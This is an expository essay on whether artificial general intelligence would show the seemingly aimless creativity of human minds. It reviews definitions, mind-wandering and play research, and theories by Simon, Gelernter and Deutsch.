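# Whether artificial general intelligence would show the seemingly purposeless creativity of human minds

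## What does it mean to create without a purpose?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. People do much of that work deliberately, but they also have ideas when they aren't trying to, such as on a walk or in the bath. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a machine with human-level intelligence would also think idly. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "creative", "purpose", "random" and "AGI" each have several meanings, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing in the middle of an argument.

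### Artificial general intelligence

Most definitions of AGI require breadth but differ on almost everything else. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide mental ability into ten domains, following the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, and count a system as AGI if it scores 100 percent in all ten. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory Google DeepMind, defines AGI more loosely as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human thinking is not general and is therefore a poor standard for generality.

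Neither definition mentions idle thought. Hendrycks and colleagues do test "ideational fluency", the speed at which someone produces ideas about a given category or object, but the tester supplies the topic. A machine could presumably pass every item without ever having an idea that nobody had asked for. In an older definition, from 2007, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, whose edited book helped bring the term into wide use, described an intelligence that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", as Moruzzi recounts in *Artificial Creativity and General Intelligence* (2020). That wording settles much of the question in advance, since a thing with worries presumably has some thoughts that serve no task, whereas a definition based on ability leaves the question open.

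Whether AGI already exists is also unsettled. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. Neither named a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no generally accepted test exists. Hassabis has estimated that AGI is two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) reports Goertzel's complaint that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacked a creative spark.

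### Creativity

The standard definition of creativity in psychology is that a creative product is both new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough, because a meaningless string of letters can be new. The philosopher Margaret Boden adds a third condition, that the product must be surprising (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Creativity*, 2023). "New" here means new to the person who has the idea. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, and neither achievement is lesser because of the other. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden treats ideas that are new in all of history as a special case of this. On this view, creativity is an ordinary part of intelligence and includes things like a witty remark at dinner.

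Boden sorts creative ideas into three kinds by how they come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Niels Bohr and Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity happens inside an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. This is a set of mostly unspoken rules that determines what is possible, much as grammar determines what counts as a sentence. Dickens explored the space of English grammar when he put seven adjectives in front of the word "sinner" to describe Scrooge, which the rules had always allowed.

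Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who gave up the assumption that all organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms and proposed that benzene is a ring. Nobody could have reached that idea while keeping to the old rules. Boden admits that the border between exploring and transforming is partly a matter of judgement, because even a small tweak to a style permits something the style used to forbid.

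None of these conditions depends on what the thinker was trying to do. Kekulé described a vision of twisting snakes, one of which seized its own tail. If he had found the benzene ring by working through the alternatives, it would have been just as new, surprising and valuable.

Whether purpose belongs in the account at all is an old dispute. Aristotle thought of the poet as a maker who chooses means to an end, such as a twist of fate in the plot to stir the audience. Kant put artistic genius down to a free play of the imagination that follows no rules and that geniuses themselves cannot explain. Everyday opinion seems to pull both ways as well. When Moruzzi and colleagues surveyed 203 people in 2019, those who doubted that AI could be creative complained that it lacked intentionality, and also that it lacked unpredictability. (The sample was small and mostly academic, as Moruzzi says.)

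The philosopher Berys Gaut holds that a creative act requires some ignorance at the outset, of the end or of the means, because someone with an exact plan has nothing left to create. But a person can be ignorant of the outcome and still have a clear purpose. One of Gaut's examples is Paul MacCready, who invented a prize-winning human-powered aircraft because he needed the money to pay off his debts. His work was instrumental, meaning that he did it for a further end. Non-instrumental work, which has no further end, can still have an aim. Someone who paints purely for the love of painting may struggle all afternoon to get the light right.

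### Three places where a purpose can lie

A purpose can lie in whatever shaped the thinker, which is evolution for a person and the training goal its designers chose for a program. It can also lie in the thinker's own aims, whether for a lifetime or an afternoon, or in a single episode of thought, which may or may not be directed at anything.

A person who doodles during a telephone call is creating without a purpose. She might draw a spiral and turn it into a snail without having planned to draw one. She has aims during the call, such as finding out when a party starts and getting off the phone, but she doesn't doodle to achieve them. Doodling may still have a purpose in an evolutionary sense. Natural selection has no intentions, so "purpose" can only mean function here. People may doodle because the habit, or some capacity behind it, helped their ancestors.

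An activity that looks like a distraction can serve a person's aims. In *What Does Doodling do?*, Andrade (2009) played 40 people a monotonous two-and-a-half-minute recorded message about a birthday party and asked them to write down who was coming. Half of them also shaded in printed shapes while they listened. In a surprise memory test afterwards, the shaders recalled 7.5 names and places on average, 29 percent more than the 5.8 recalled by the others. The shading was only similar to doodling, because Andrade avoided free drawing in case it made people self-conscious, and she told them the shading would relieve boredom, which gave them a reason that an ordinary doodler may not have. A benefit in a laboratory is also weak evidence about why a behavior evolved.

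The doodler's drifting is an example of purposeless-seeming thought, meaning thought that serves no goal the thinker has at that moment. The word "seeming" allows for a function that turns up later, as one perhaps did in Andrade's experiment.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. Suppose a user gives an LLM the same recording and asks for a list of the guests. The message also mentions a cat called Ben, whom somebody has to fetch from the vet. The model lists the guests correctly and then adds a rhyming couplet about Ben.

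Considered on its own, the couplet is as purposeless as the snail, since the user asked for names. The training that shaped the model, however, had plenty of purpose. Its engineers first trained it to predict the next word and then to increase a reward, a numerical signal that scores its behaviour, and perhaps the people who rated its answers enjoyed some whimsy. It is harder to say whether the couplet serves any aim of the model's own. Some people hold that a program has no aims, so the nearest thing to one is the user's request, which the couplet does not serve. Others would credit the model with something like a wish to please, which the couplet might serve.

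One observer could therefore call the couplet pointless and another could say it came from the training goal, and both could be right. A training goal also doesn't determine in detail what the trained system will do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, considers the early language models general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, even though they were trained only to predict the next word.

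### Rules, chance and surprise

A machine can follow rules without pursuing a goal. A process is mechanistic if it follows physical or computational rules, and purposeful if it is directed at a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) separates the two properties by comparing machines. People design a roulette wheel so that its motion has no goal. A clockmaker has a purpose in building a clock, but the clock's hands do not move toward any final position. The paper calls a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful because signals from the target keep correcting its course.

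All of these machines obey physics equally, so obeying physics cannot be what makes the torpedo purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that purpose and determinism are not opposites. They counted as purposeful any behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal, a phrase they themselves thought vague, and this does not require the torpedo to want anything. Obeying physics does not make people's behaviour purposeful either, since a person's brain follows physical law both when she fills in a tax return and when she stares out of the window.

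A process can be unpredictable without being random. Boden (1994) uses the standard example of the weather in *Precis of The creative mind*. Even if physical law determines every gust, nobody can know the starting conditions well enough to forecast far ahead. Boden also describes a weaker, relative randomness, in which something determines a choice but has no connection with the style of thinking at hand. She mentions a jazz drummer with Tourette's syndrome whose tics make his sticks strike at unexpected moments. The tics have causes, but they are random relative to the music. The drummer is skilled enough to cover for them, and at his best he turns them into improvisations he would not otherwise have thought of. Boden emphasizes that skill. In her view, chance without any constraints yields at most a few curiosities.

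An unpredictable move can still have a purpose. A chess program's moves are about as goal-directed as anything a machine does, yet Boden recalls that Deep Blue once played a combination so unlike a computer's play that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, accused its makers of cheating.

A result is "emergent" if the designer did not specify it. In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Boden replies that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but that this may be much more than the programmer explicitly told it to do.

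Her most striking case comes from the University of Sussex, where a team tried to evolve an oscillating electronic circuit. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a set of designs and keeps the ones that perform best, and ran it on real hardware. The result was a primitive radio receiver. The circuit was acting as an aerial and picking up a signal from a nearby computer monitor, and its behaviour depended on accidents such as the order in which someone had set the switches and a soldering iron plugged in on a workbench. The radio was emergent because nobody had specified one. It still had a purpose in one sense, because the algorithm was selecting for oscillation and the radio was an unforeseen way of getting it.

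### Two claims

The reproduction claim is that recreating human intelligence must also recreate its unpredictable ways of thinking that are not a means to an end. The physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist David Gelernter hold versions of it. The pure-purpose claim is that everything a machine intelligence does must serve the goals its makers built or trained it to pursue. The essayist Gwern Branwen defends a similar view.

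Whether purposeless creativity conflicts with the pure-purpose claim depends on where the purpose is supposed to lie. If the claim is only about the training goal, it allows a machine to write any number of couplets about cats, provided that the habit came out of training and served that goal overall. They conflict if the claim extends to single episodes, so that every stretch of the machine's thinking has to be a means to something.

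Even then, the two claims do not cover all the possibilities, because each is about what must happen. A machine might be able to think aimlessly without having to. It might do so after one kind of training but never after another, or only when people give it time. Both claims would then be false, and whether a particular AGI daydreamed would depend on how people had built it and what they let it do.

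## How much human creative thinking is aimless, and what is it for?

*When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019) asked professional writers and theoretical physicists to keep a diary of their ideas. In the first of two studies, 53 writers and 45 physicists answered an emailed survey every night for two weeks. In the second, 60 writers and 27 physicists did the same for one week. Each night they described their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one, and reported what they were doing and thinking about when it came.

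The researchers looked for ideas that came during mind wandering, when attention drifts from the current task to unrelated, self-generated thoughts. They counted an idea only if the person had been doing something unrelated to work, such as paying a bill, and thinking about something other than the problem the idea was about. By this strict test, 19.9 percent of the ideas in the first study and 19.2 percent in the second came during mind wandering. The rest came to people who were working or already thinking about the problem.

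When people rated their ideas that night, they judged those from mind wandering about as creative and important as the rest. The ratings held up equally well when the researchers sent the ideas back to them three or six months later. Ideas were more likely to come during mind wandering if they concerned a problem on which someone was stuck. In the first study, 26 percent of those ideas came during mind wandering, against 14 percent of ideas about problems that were going steadily. In the second study, the figures were 20 and 9 percent.

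Ideas from mind wandering also felt like "aha" moments more often. That feeling is a doubtful guide to quality, because people first rated their "aha" ideas as more creative and important than their other ideas, but at the follow-up they lowered their ratings of the "aha" ideas more than those of the others.

The figure of a fifth is hard to interpret without knowing how people spent their days. Someone who works for eight hours and is awake for sixteen has another eight hours in which ideas can come, so an idle hour may well produce fewer ideas than a working one. Gable and colleagues accept this but reply that it is notable that ideas come in idle hours at all. They also accept that their evidence is correlational and self-reported.

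The ideas also had a longer-term purpose, since they were for the person's job and many concerned projects already under way. When a screenwriter sees how to fix a scene while she is paying the gas bill, the thought serves no goal she has at that moment, but she may have spent the whole week on that scene. We can't tell from the diaries whether paying the bill helped her in a way that another hour at the desk would not have.

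### Does a wandering mind help?

Psychologists use the term "incubation" for setting a problem aside and returning to it later, which often helps. *Propensity or diversity?* (Teng and Lien, 2022) describes an analysis of many earlier experiments in which an undemanding task during the break generally helped more than a demanding task or rest. Undemanding tasks leave the mind free to wander, so it was natural to suspect that the wandering itself helps.

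In 2012, Benjamin Baird and colleagues tested that suspicion in *Inspired by Distraction*. They measured divergent thinking, or producing many varied answers to an open question, by asking people for unusual uses of a common object such as a brick. Between two attempts, some people did an easy task, some did a hard one, some rested and some had no break. Those who did the easy task improved the most, and they afterwards reported more mind wandering than those who did the hard task. Baird and colleagues concluded that mind wandering had led people to new uses.

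The evidence linking mind wandering to the improvement had gaps from the start. Teng and Lien point out that the people who rested improved less than those given the easy task, even though both groups reported about the same amount of mind wandering. Baird and colleagues also didn't check whether the people whose minds wandered most improved most.

The paper still became very influential. In *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, Murray, Liang and colleagues counted 914 citations of it by April 2021. They also ran two experiments, with 443 people in all, to try to replicate the effect. During the break, participants watched a stream of digits. In the easy version, they said whether each red digit was odd or even. In the hard version, when a red digit appeared, they said whether the digit two steps earlier was odd or even. About once a minute, the task paused and participants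 reported what they had been thinking about.

Task difficulty had the expected effect on people's attention. In the second experiment, those with the easy task reported thoughts unrelated to the experiment at 32 percent of the interruptions, and those with the hard task at only 9 percent. But more than three times as much wandering brought no gain in creativity. On a five-point scale, judges gave the second attempts an average of 2.48 after the easy task and 2.51 after the hard one. Individuals who wandered more did not score higher either. (The first experiment had the same outcome but is weaker evidence, because participants had no first attempt and so had nothing to incubate.)

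Other researchers have also failed to find the effect. Bridget Smeekens and Michael Kane found no link between mind wandering and divergent thinking in any of three experiments. The interruptions may have broken up people's trains of thought, so Lena Steindorf and colleagues compared breaks with and without interruptions, and found that the interruptions made no difference.

Murray and colleagues suspect that the trouble lies in what psychologists count as mind wandering. Someone who frets about an exam or replays an argument with a partner is off task but hardly exploring. Off-task thoughts are also often plans, and a person who plans her dinner during a dull experiment has only replaced the experimenter's goal with her own. Plenty of mind wandering therefore has an aim, and a study that lumps planning, worry and free drifting together can reveal little about what the drifting does.

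Teng and Lien tried to separate the amount of mind wandering from its variety. They analysed results from 90 students who had got stuck while listing uses for bricks and chopsticks. Of these, 29 spent a ten-minute break doing the easy digit task, 30 spent it concentrating on their breathing, and 31 had no break. The students who did the digit task wandered more often than those who concentrated on their breathing, but did no better afterwards than those who had no break. The breathing group did better than the students without a break on one measure, the number of new categories of use.

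Teng and Lien think this is because the breathing group had fewer but more varied stray thoughts, but the evidence for this is weak. Each student rated how varied her thoughts had been only once, after the break, and the difference between the two groups' ratings was not statistically significant. Across both groups, students who reported more varied thoughts did find more new categories, but variety explained only about 6 percent of the differences in how many they found.

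In *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025) tested 85 adults from a Chinese university and a food-processing company on divergent and convergent thinking. Convergent thinking means finding the single right answer, in this case a word that goes with three others, as "ice" goes with "cream", "skate" and "water". They detected no link between mind wandering and improvement in divergent thinking.

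People who had noticed their minds wandering improved more on easy word puzzles they had seen before, and people whose minds had wandered without their noticing improved less on new word puzzles of medium difficulty. Both results are weak evidence, because there were only two easy puzzles and the researchers checked so many combinations of wandering, difficulty and familiarity that a few were likely to show a link by chance.

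People who daydream a lot in general may still be more creative. Preiss, Grau and colleagues gave five creativity tests to 405 Chilean high school students (*Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought*, 2026), and those who reported daydreaming more often did better on four of them. The exception was verbal divergent thinking, which Baird and colleagues had tested. Students who reported more pleasant mind wandering did worse on both verbal tests. The study also can't show whether daydreaming makes people more creative, since imaginative teenagers may simply have more to daydream about.

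The evidence is mixed, but it leans against the claim that letting the mind wander during a short break improves divergent thinking. Breaks help, and ideas do come to people who are thinking about something else, but nobody has shown that mind wandering produces those ideas. Murray and colleagues suggest that it might take days or weeks, and a problem the person cares about, in which case a fifteen-minute experiment on uses for a brick is a poor test. That may be right, but the best evidence of that kind so far comes from diaries, which can't show whether mind wandering caused the ideas or only coincided with them.

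### The default mode network

The default mode network is a set of brain regions that are more active when a person is not occupied with an outside task. Imaging studies have linked it to daydreaming, memory and scores on creativity tests. These links don't show whether the network contributes to creative thinking, so two teams disturbed it with electric current while patients thought of uses for everyday objects.

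Shofty, Gonen and colleagues (2022), in *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking*, worked with 13 people in Tel Aviv who were having brain tumours removed. Surgeons keep such patients awake to find and spare the areas needed for speech. Each patient first named uses for five objects without stimulation. They then named uses for five other objects while the surgeons applied current to a spot on the left side of the brain, which temporarily disables a patch about two millimetres across. The team had mapped the default mode network beforehand with a scanner, and the planned spot was inside it in nine patients and outside it in four.

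Under stimulation the patients thought of fewer uses, but these were as original as before, judged by how rarely a comparison group of healthy adults had given the same answers. But the paper's title is stronger than the planned test supports, because the team found no difference between patients stimulated inside the network and patients stimulated outside it.

The researchers suspected that the current had missed some of its targets, since an exposed brain can shift during surgery. They regrouped the patients by how closely the connections of the spot the current had actually reached matched the standard network. The number of uses fell clearly only in patients with a close match. The study had 13 patients, and the researchers devised this comparison after the first one had failed, so the result is a good reason to run another study but not much more. All the patients also had the same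 five objects first and the same five second, so harder objects or tiredness could explain part of the drop.

In *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking* (2024), the second team, Bartoli, Devara and colleagues, studied 13 people with epilepsy in Houston whose doctors had placed electrodes deep in their brains to monitor seizures. Nine received stimulation inside the network, mostly in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Software scored the originality of each suggested use from 0 to 2 by how far its meaning was from the object. The typical score fell from 0.97 to 0.94 during stimulation and recovered afterwards. Neither the number of uses, weighted by how much they differed from one another, nor the number of categories changed significantly.

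The Tel Aviv patients therefore produced fewer ideas without a drop in originality, while the Houston patients produced as many ideas as before, but slightly less original ones. The results may differ because the teams stimulated different parts of the brain and measured originality differently. Chance may also explain the difference, since there were so few patients. The Houston team also didn't stimulate any areas outside the network, so it could not show that this network matters more than any other.

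The Houston patients also did a mind-wandering task. They looked at a coloured shape for 20 seconds, let their thoughts drift, and then described what they were thinking about. Stimulation had no measurable effect on how far their thoughts strayed from the shape. By the team's main measure, the network was more active while patients described their thoughts than while their minds wandered, and Bartoli and colleagues attributed this to the effort of remembering.

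Both studies therefore mostly concern creativity on request. If the default mode network helps a patient think of uses for a shoe when a researcher asks her to, then activity in the network does not show that someone is thinking aimlessly. A mind could presumably use the same processes without ever being idle.

### Play and useless curiosity

Play is observable behaviour that looks purposeless, and biologists have had to define it without reports of what the animal was thinking. In *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, gives five criteria, all of which a behaviour must meet to count as play.

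1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the setting where it occurs. A kitten that pounces on a ball of wool gets nothing to eat.
2. It is spontaneous, pleasurable or autotelic, which means pursued for its own sake.
3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing. The kitten may exaggerate the pounce, leave out the killing bite, or start long before it needs to hunt.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in the rigid way that a caged animal paces.
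5. The animal is well fed, healthy and free from stress when it begins.

The first criterion requires only that a behaviour be useless where it occurs, so a behaviour can count as play whether or not it proves useful later. The fifth criterion reflects that hungry and frightened animals mostly stop playing.

Children's play involves goals, but odd ones. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz showed this with four- and five-year-olds in *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023), which Gershman discusses in *Subjective functions* (2025). They fixed pencils to a wall, some within easy reach and some so high that a child had to jump. Most children who were simply told to get a pencil took an easy one, while those told they could play a game to get it tended to jump for a high one.

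In another experiment, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral made of tape and coloured dots. Every child walked straight to the box when told to get the stickers, but most followed the spiral when told to play.

Once a playing child has decided that the way to the stickers is along the spiral, she follows it, so her actions aren't random. Gershman calls this conditional rationality, the efficient pursuit of a goal that may have no point of its own. Even two-year-olds do something similar. When they watch an adult squirt imaginary toothpaste on one of two toy pigs, they clean that one.

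Adults seem no different from children. Bruce Masters, for example, holds a record for visiting 46,495 pubs. In the pencil and sticker experiments, however, an adult had suggested the game, so the results show more about what children think playing involves than about what they do unprompted.

People and animals also seek information they can't use. Gershman describes a 1974 experiment by Kendall in which pigeons chose between two options. One showed a white light and then always gave food. The other gave food only half the time, but first showed a green light if food was coming or a red light if it wasn't. The pigeons couldn't act on the lights, but they still preferred the second option, which gave them half as much food. When the coloured lights no longer predicted food, the pigeons strongly preferred the option that always gave food.

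The pigeons may have liked the green light as a signal of good news, rather than wanting to know the outcome. People make similar choices. Daniel Bennett and colleagues found in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2016) that volunteers would pay to learn the outcome of a lottery early, even though they could do nothing with the knowledge.

This curiosity has limits. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, often avoid the genetic test for it, even though the result could help them plan. How much people want to know something is only loosely related to how useful it would be to them.

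### Four explanations

Play uses energy and can attract predators. Mind wandering makes people worse at reading and many other tasks. Both therefore need explaining, and the explanations have different implications for a mind that did not evolve.

The oldest explanation is practice. The philosopher Karl Groos argued in *The Play of Animals* (1896) that young animals play to train the skills they will need as adults. The idea is plausible but has been hard to confirm. Lynda Sharpe followed wild meerkats in the Kalahari and reported in 2005 that those that play-fought most when young were no more likely to win their fights as adults. Practice may well matter for other species and other skills.

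Even where play does serve as practice, this explanation ties it to a particular way of life. A kitten has to practise because real hunting is dangerous and its childhood is short. It also has to build the skill into its own muscles and nerves, since no other cat can transfer it. An intelligence that could copy a skill from another system would not need to play for this reason. Gwern Branwen argues more broadly that machines escape the constraints that make play useful. If play is practice, then it is a feature of animals with bodies and short lives, and intelligence in general requires only some kind of learning.

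A second explanation is that seemingly aimless activity is exploration that proves useful later. A child who jumps for the high pencil finds out how high she can jump. Gershman reads Chu and Schulz's results this way, and his own model of how an agent might choose its goals starts from the same idea. He also cites experiments in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks at which they were improving, a sensible preference for someone who wants to learn as much as possible. The same reasoning might apply to thought, since a mind that drifts among unrelated memories could find a connection it would never have looked for. The evidence for this is weak, though, because it relies heavily on Baird's experiment. Murray and colleagues mention one theorist who cites nothing else for the claim that mind wandering is a form of exploration.

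Exploration, unlike practice, is useful to more than just animals. Any learner that doesn't know what it will need to do in the future has to gather some information before it knows how it will use it. A short life is, if anything, a reason to explore less. Someone spending one night in a town should eat where a friend recommended, but someone who has just moved there should try several restaurants, because she has years to use what she learns. A machine that expected to run for a long time would have more reason to explore than a person has.

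The exploring would not have to be aimless, however. A system could set aside a tenth of its time for trying things out and be able to explain exactly why. Children explore because it is fun, and any benefits are unplanned. A machine might need a similar liking for novelty wherever it could not work out the benefits in advance, which will often happen because it is hard to value a discovery before making it. So on this explanation, a general intelligence would almost have to explore, and aimless exploration is one way to do it.

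The strongest claim that aimless thinking is necessary comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) argues that every real gain in knowledge requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to keep the ones selected. Natural selection works like this, and Campbell thought creative thinking does too, with most of the trials taking place inside the head.

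He called a variation "blind" if the thinker has no foreknowledge that makes the right one more likely to come up than the wrong ones. Blind variations need not be random. Someone who tries every combination of a padlock in order, from 000 to 999, is still proceeding blindly.

Campbell thought that even experts depend on blind trial. An obvious objection is that a chemist proposing a structure for a molecule ignores countless possibilities that a beginner would waste time on. Campbell answered that the chemist's shortcuts are themselves knowledge that somebody once gained by blind trial, and that when those shortcuts no longer help, the chemist has to guess as blindly as anyone.

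Dean Keith Simonton, another psychologist, made blindness a matter of degree. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), he defines the creativity of an idea as

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the probability that the thinker would have come up with the idea straight away, u is how useful the idea turns out to be, and v is how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. If a fully useful idea (u = 1) was obvious and its value well known, with p and v both at 0.9, its creativity is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If it was unlikely and its value mostly unknown, with p and v both at 0.1, its creativity is 0.81. A useless idea scores 0 however unlikely it was. The formula is a definition, so it cannot be evidence that creative people think blindly, but it shows why, on Simonton's view, nobody can be highly creative while knowing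 in advance which idea will work.

If Campbell is right, any intelligence that discovers things needs blind variation, whether or not it has a body. But a blind search can still have a purpose. The person with the padlock doesn't know which number will open it, but she knows she wants it open. The Sussex team whose circuit turned into a radio wanted an oscillator. Daydreaming could supply blind variations, but so could a deliberate search that generates guesses and tests them, and Campbell's three conditions don't favour daydreaming.

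The last possibility is that aimless thought and play are by-products with no function of their own. Burghardt suspects play began this way. He thinks it first appears in animals that have spare energy and parents to protect them, and that only some kinds later become useful.

Mind wandering could have a similar origin. People need to turn their attention away from their surroundings to remember, plan and imagine, and that ability may also operate at unhelpful moments. Gable and colleagues suggest that creative ideas may help explain why people spend so much time in a state that often harms them. But a harmful habit can also persist because losing it would do more harm than keeping it, and Baird's result has failed to replicate, which removes one of the better reasons for thinking that mind wandering is useful.

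Some by-products are unavoidable. The redness of human blood has no function, but it comes with haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Aimless thought might be inseparable from intelligence in the same way. If it comes from the ability to think about things that are not present, any mind with that ability might be prone to wandering. Aimless thought might instead come from something peculiar to brains, which stay active for as long as their owners live, whereas a computer program can stop when it has finished its work.

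## Does recreating human intelligence mean recreating its aimless thinking?

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in *The Imitation of Man by Machine* that anyone who expects machines to think as people do has misunderstood human thought. He named three features of human thinking that computer programs lacked: it is part of a long process of growth, it is closely tied to feelings from the start and never quite loses that tie, and it nearly always serves several motives at once.

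Someone who is hungry, in love and behind on her rent can daydream about any of these while she tries to do algebra, but a program with a single goal has no other goal for its thinking to drift toward.

Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the programs of the day, agreed in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that Neisser had described them correctly. They pursued a single goal because every step served the program at the top of a hierarchy. For example, a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street calls a smaller program for walking one block, which calls for a step with the left foot.

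Simon thought programmers could change this without starting again. They could give a program a queue of goals, so that it finishes its current job before dealing with a need such as hunger. They could also make it judge each option by several criteria. A gentleman who dresses for dinner wants both to eat and to eat properly, and Simon saw no need to call either of these "the goal". Chess programs already weighed the safety of their pieces against control of the centre, and he saw no reason why they could not consider beauty as well.

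Some needs can't wait in a queue, so part of the system has to keep watch and be able to push the current task aside. The trigger may be a loud noise, an empty stomach or a memory that arouses anxiety. Simon thought that much of what people call emotion is interruption of this kind. (He doubted that this explained the intense emotion people can feel while listening to music, which doesn't come from an interruption.)

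A machine built to this plan would have thoughts useless for the task at hand, but most of them would still serve some other goal, as planning dinner during a dull experiment does. Simon came closest to describing idle curiosity when he discussed an old dispute about whether animals learn things unrelated to what they currently want. He concluded that they do, mainly when they have no more pressing need, because their attention is then free to settle on whatever is around. According to Burghardt, the animals that play are also the well-fed and relaxed ones.

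Simon's reply covered feelings and multiple motives but left growth and development to another paper. He set out to explain how a busy mind survives in an unpredictable world, and did not try to explain why an idle mind would have ideas.

### Gelernter's falling focus

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, holds that aimless thought is a basic part of intelligence. In *Dream-Logic, the Internet and Artificial Thought* (2010), he objects to equating thinking with reasoning, since someone who stops work and gazes out of the window is still thinking. He concludes that no computer will think like a person unless it can free-associate, letting each thought call up the next without direction. He says the same about hallucinating, because people do that whenever they dream.

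He had already described the theory behind this, which he calls the cognitive continuum, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Lost in the Woods* (MIT Technology Review, 2007). It starts from the observation that mental focus varies and tends to fall during the day. At high focus, a person can follow a proof because she can keep the premises and the goal in mind and choose each step. As her focus drops, she relies less on reasoning and more on memory, for instance by doing what worked last time. When it drops further, she looks out of the window and one recollection leads to another, though she can still go back to work when she likes. On the edge of sleep she loses all control of her thoughts, and then she dreams.

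Emotion becomes more important on the way down, because she increasingly relives her memories instead of inspecting them. Gelernter treats an emotion as a compressed label for a memory, a "mental bar code". Two different memories can have the same label. A man's memories of the first warm day of spring and a first trip to the cinema with a girl may have no people, places or events in common, but if they evoke similar enough emotions in him, either may remind him of the other.

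Gelernter thinks the root of creativity, or at least one root, is finding new analogies between things that seem unlike. Shakespeare compared a person to a summer's day, though the two look nothing alike. Gelernter's theory is that both gave Shakespeare the same feeling. Emotion links thoughts in this way mostly when focus is low, so Gelernter concludes that people can be creative only once their thoughts have started to drift.

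He calls conscious software "hugely unlikely" because he thinks consciousness probably depends on the chemistry of the brain, as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of plants. He thinks engineers could still simulate the continuum, with one software model for consciousness, another for memory and a rhythm that moves the system between high and low focus. Simulated emotions would be enough for this, but the system would also need a model of a body, because real emotions involve the body. He suggests training software to imitate one person's emotional responses. The result would be what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing.

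Gelernter made a stronger claim in a later book, *The Tides of Mind*, writing that "Being is not computable" and that feelings aren't either. Nicholas Carr, reviewing the book in First Things' *Supple Mind*, took this to mean that software cannot replicate the open-ended thinking at the low end of the spectrum. The book is consistent with Gelernter's earlier essays if he meant only that software can't feel anything. But if he meant that software can't do that kind of thinking at all, he has given up on the simulation he once proposed.

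Carr also complained that Gelernter had tested his observations too little against laboratory research. The same is true of the essays, which rely on introspection and poetry. Much of the description matches the common experience of falling asleep, but the claim that creativity requires drifting thoughts is harder to accept, because most of the ideas in Gable's diary studies did not come during mind wandering. Gelernter could reply that when a physicist's focus weakens at her desk, her thoughts may drift while staying on the problem, which the diary studies would not have counted as mind wandering.

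Even if matching emotions do produce analogies, a program wouldn't have to drift to find the matches. It could calculate E for every memory, sort the results and examine the closest pairs, all at full alertness. Gwern Branwen has proposed something roughly similar for language models, a background loop that searches for unexpected connections. Some analogies also don't seem to need a shared feeling. The atom reminded Bohr and Rutherford of the solar system because both have small bodies around a heavy centre, and a program can look for similarities of structure directly. Gelernter may have described how people notice remote connections, but he hasn't shown that this is the only way to do it.

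### Deutsch's changing goals

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues from the nature of knowledge instead of from tiredness and dreams. A prehistoric child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it can't see what the groove is for. To learn the technique, she has to guess the groove's purpose and criticise her guesses until she finds one that holds up. Deutsch takes this account from the philosopher Karl Popper and applies it to all new explanations, in any mind that has them. Adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses isn't enough, because the right guess may not be among them.

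Deutsch thinks people make and criticise goals in the same way. He illustrates this with chess. A game has far too many possible continuations to search them all, so programmers since Alan Turing in 1948 have improved chess programs by confining the search ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could choose not to, or decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. A chess program can't have such ideas because its designers have ruled them out, which is why it plays so well.

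So an AGI's search for understanding has no objective fixed in advance. It creates its objectives along the way and keeps revising them, as it does with its other ideas. Deutsch infers that nobody can specify a fixed test for whether an AGI has given the right output, and that engineers will never build an AGI by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

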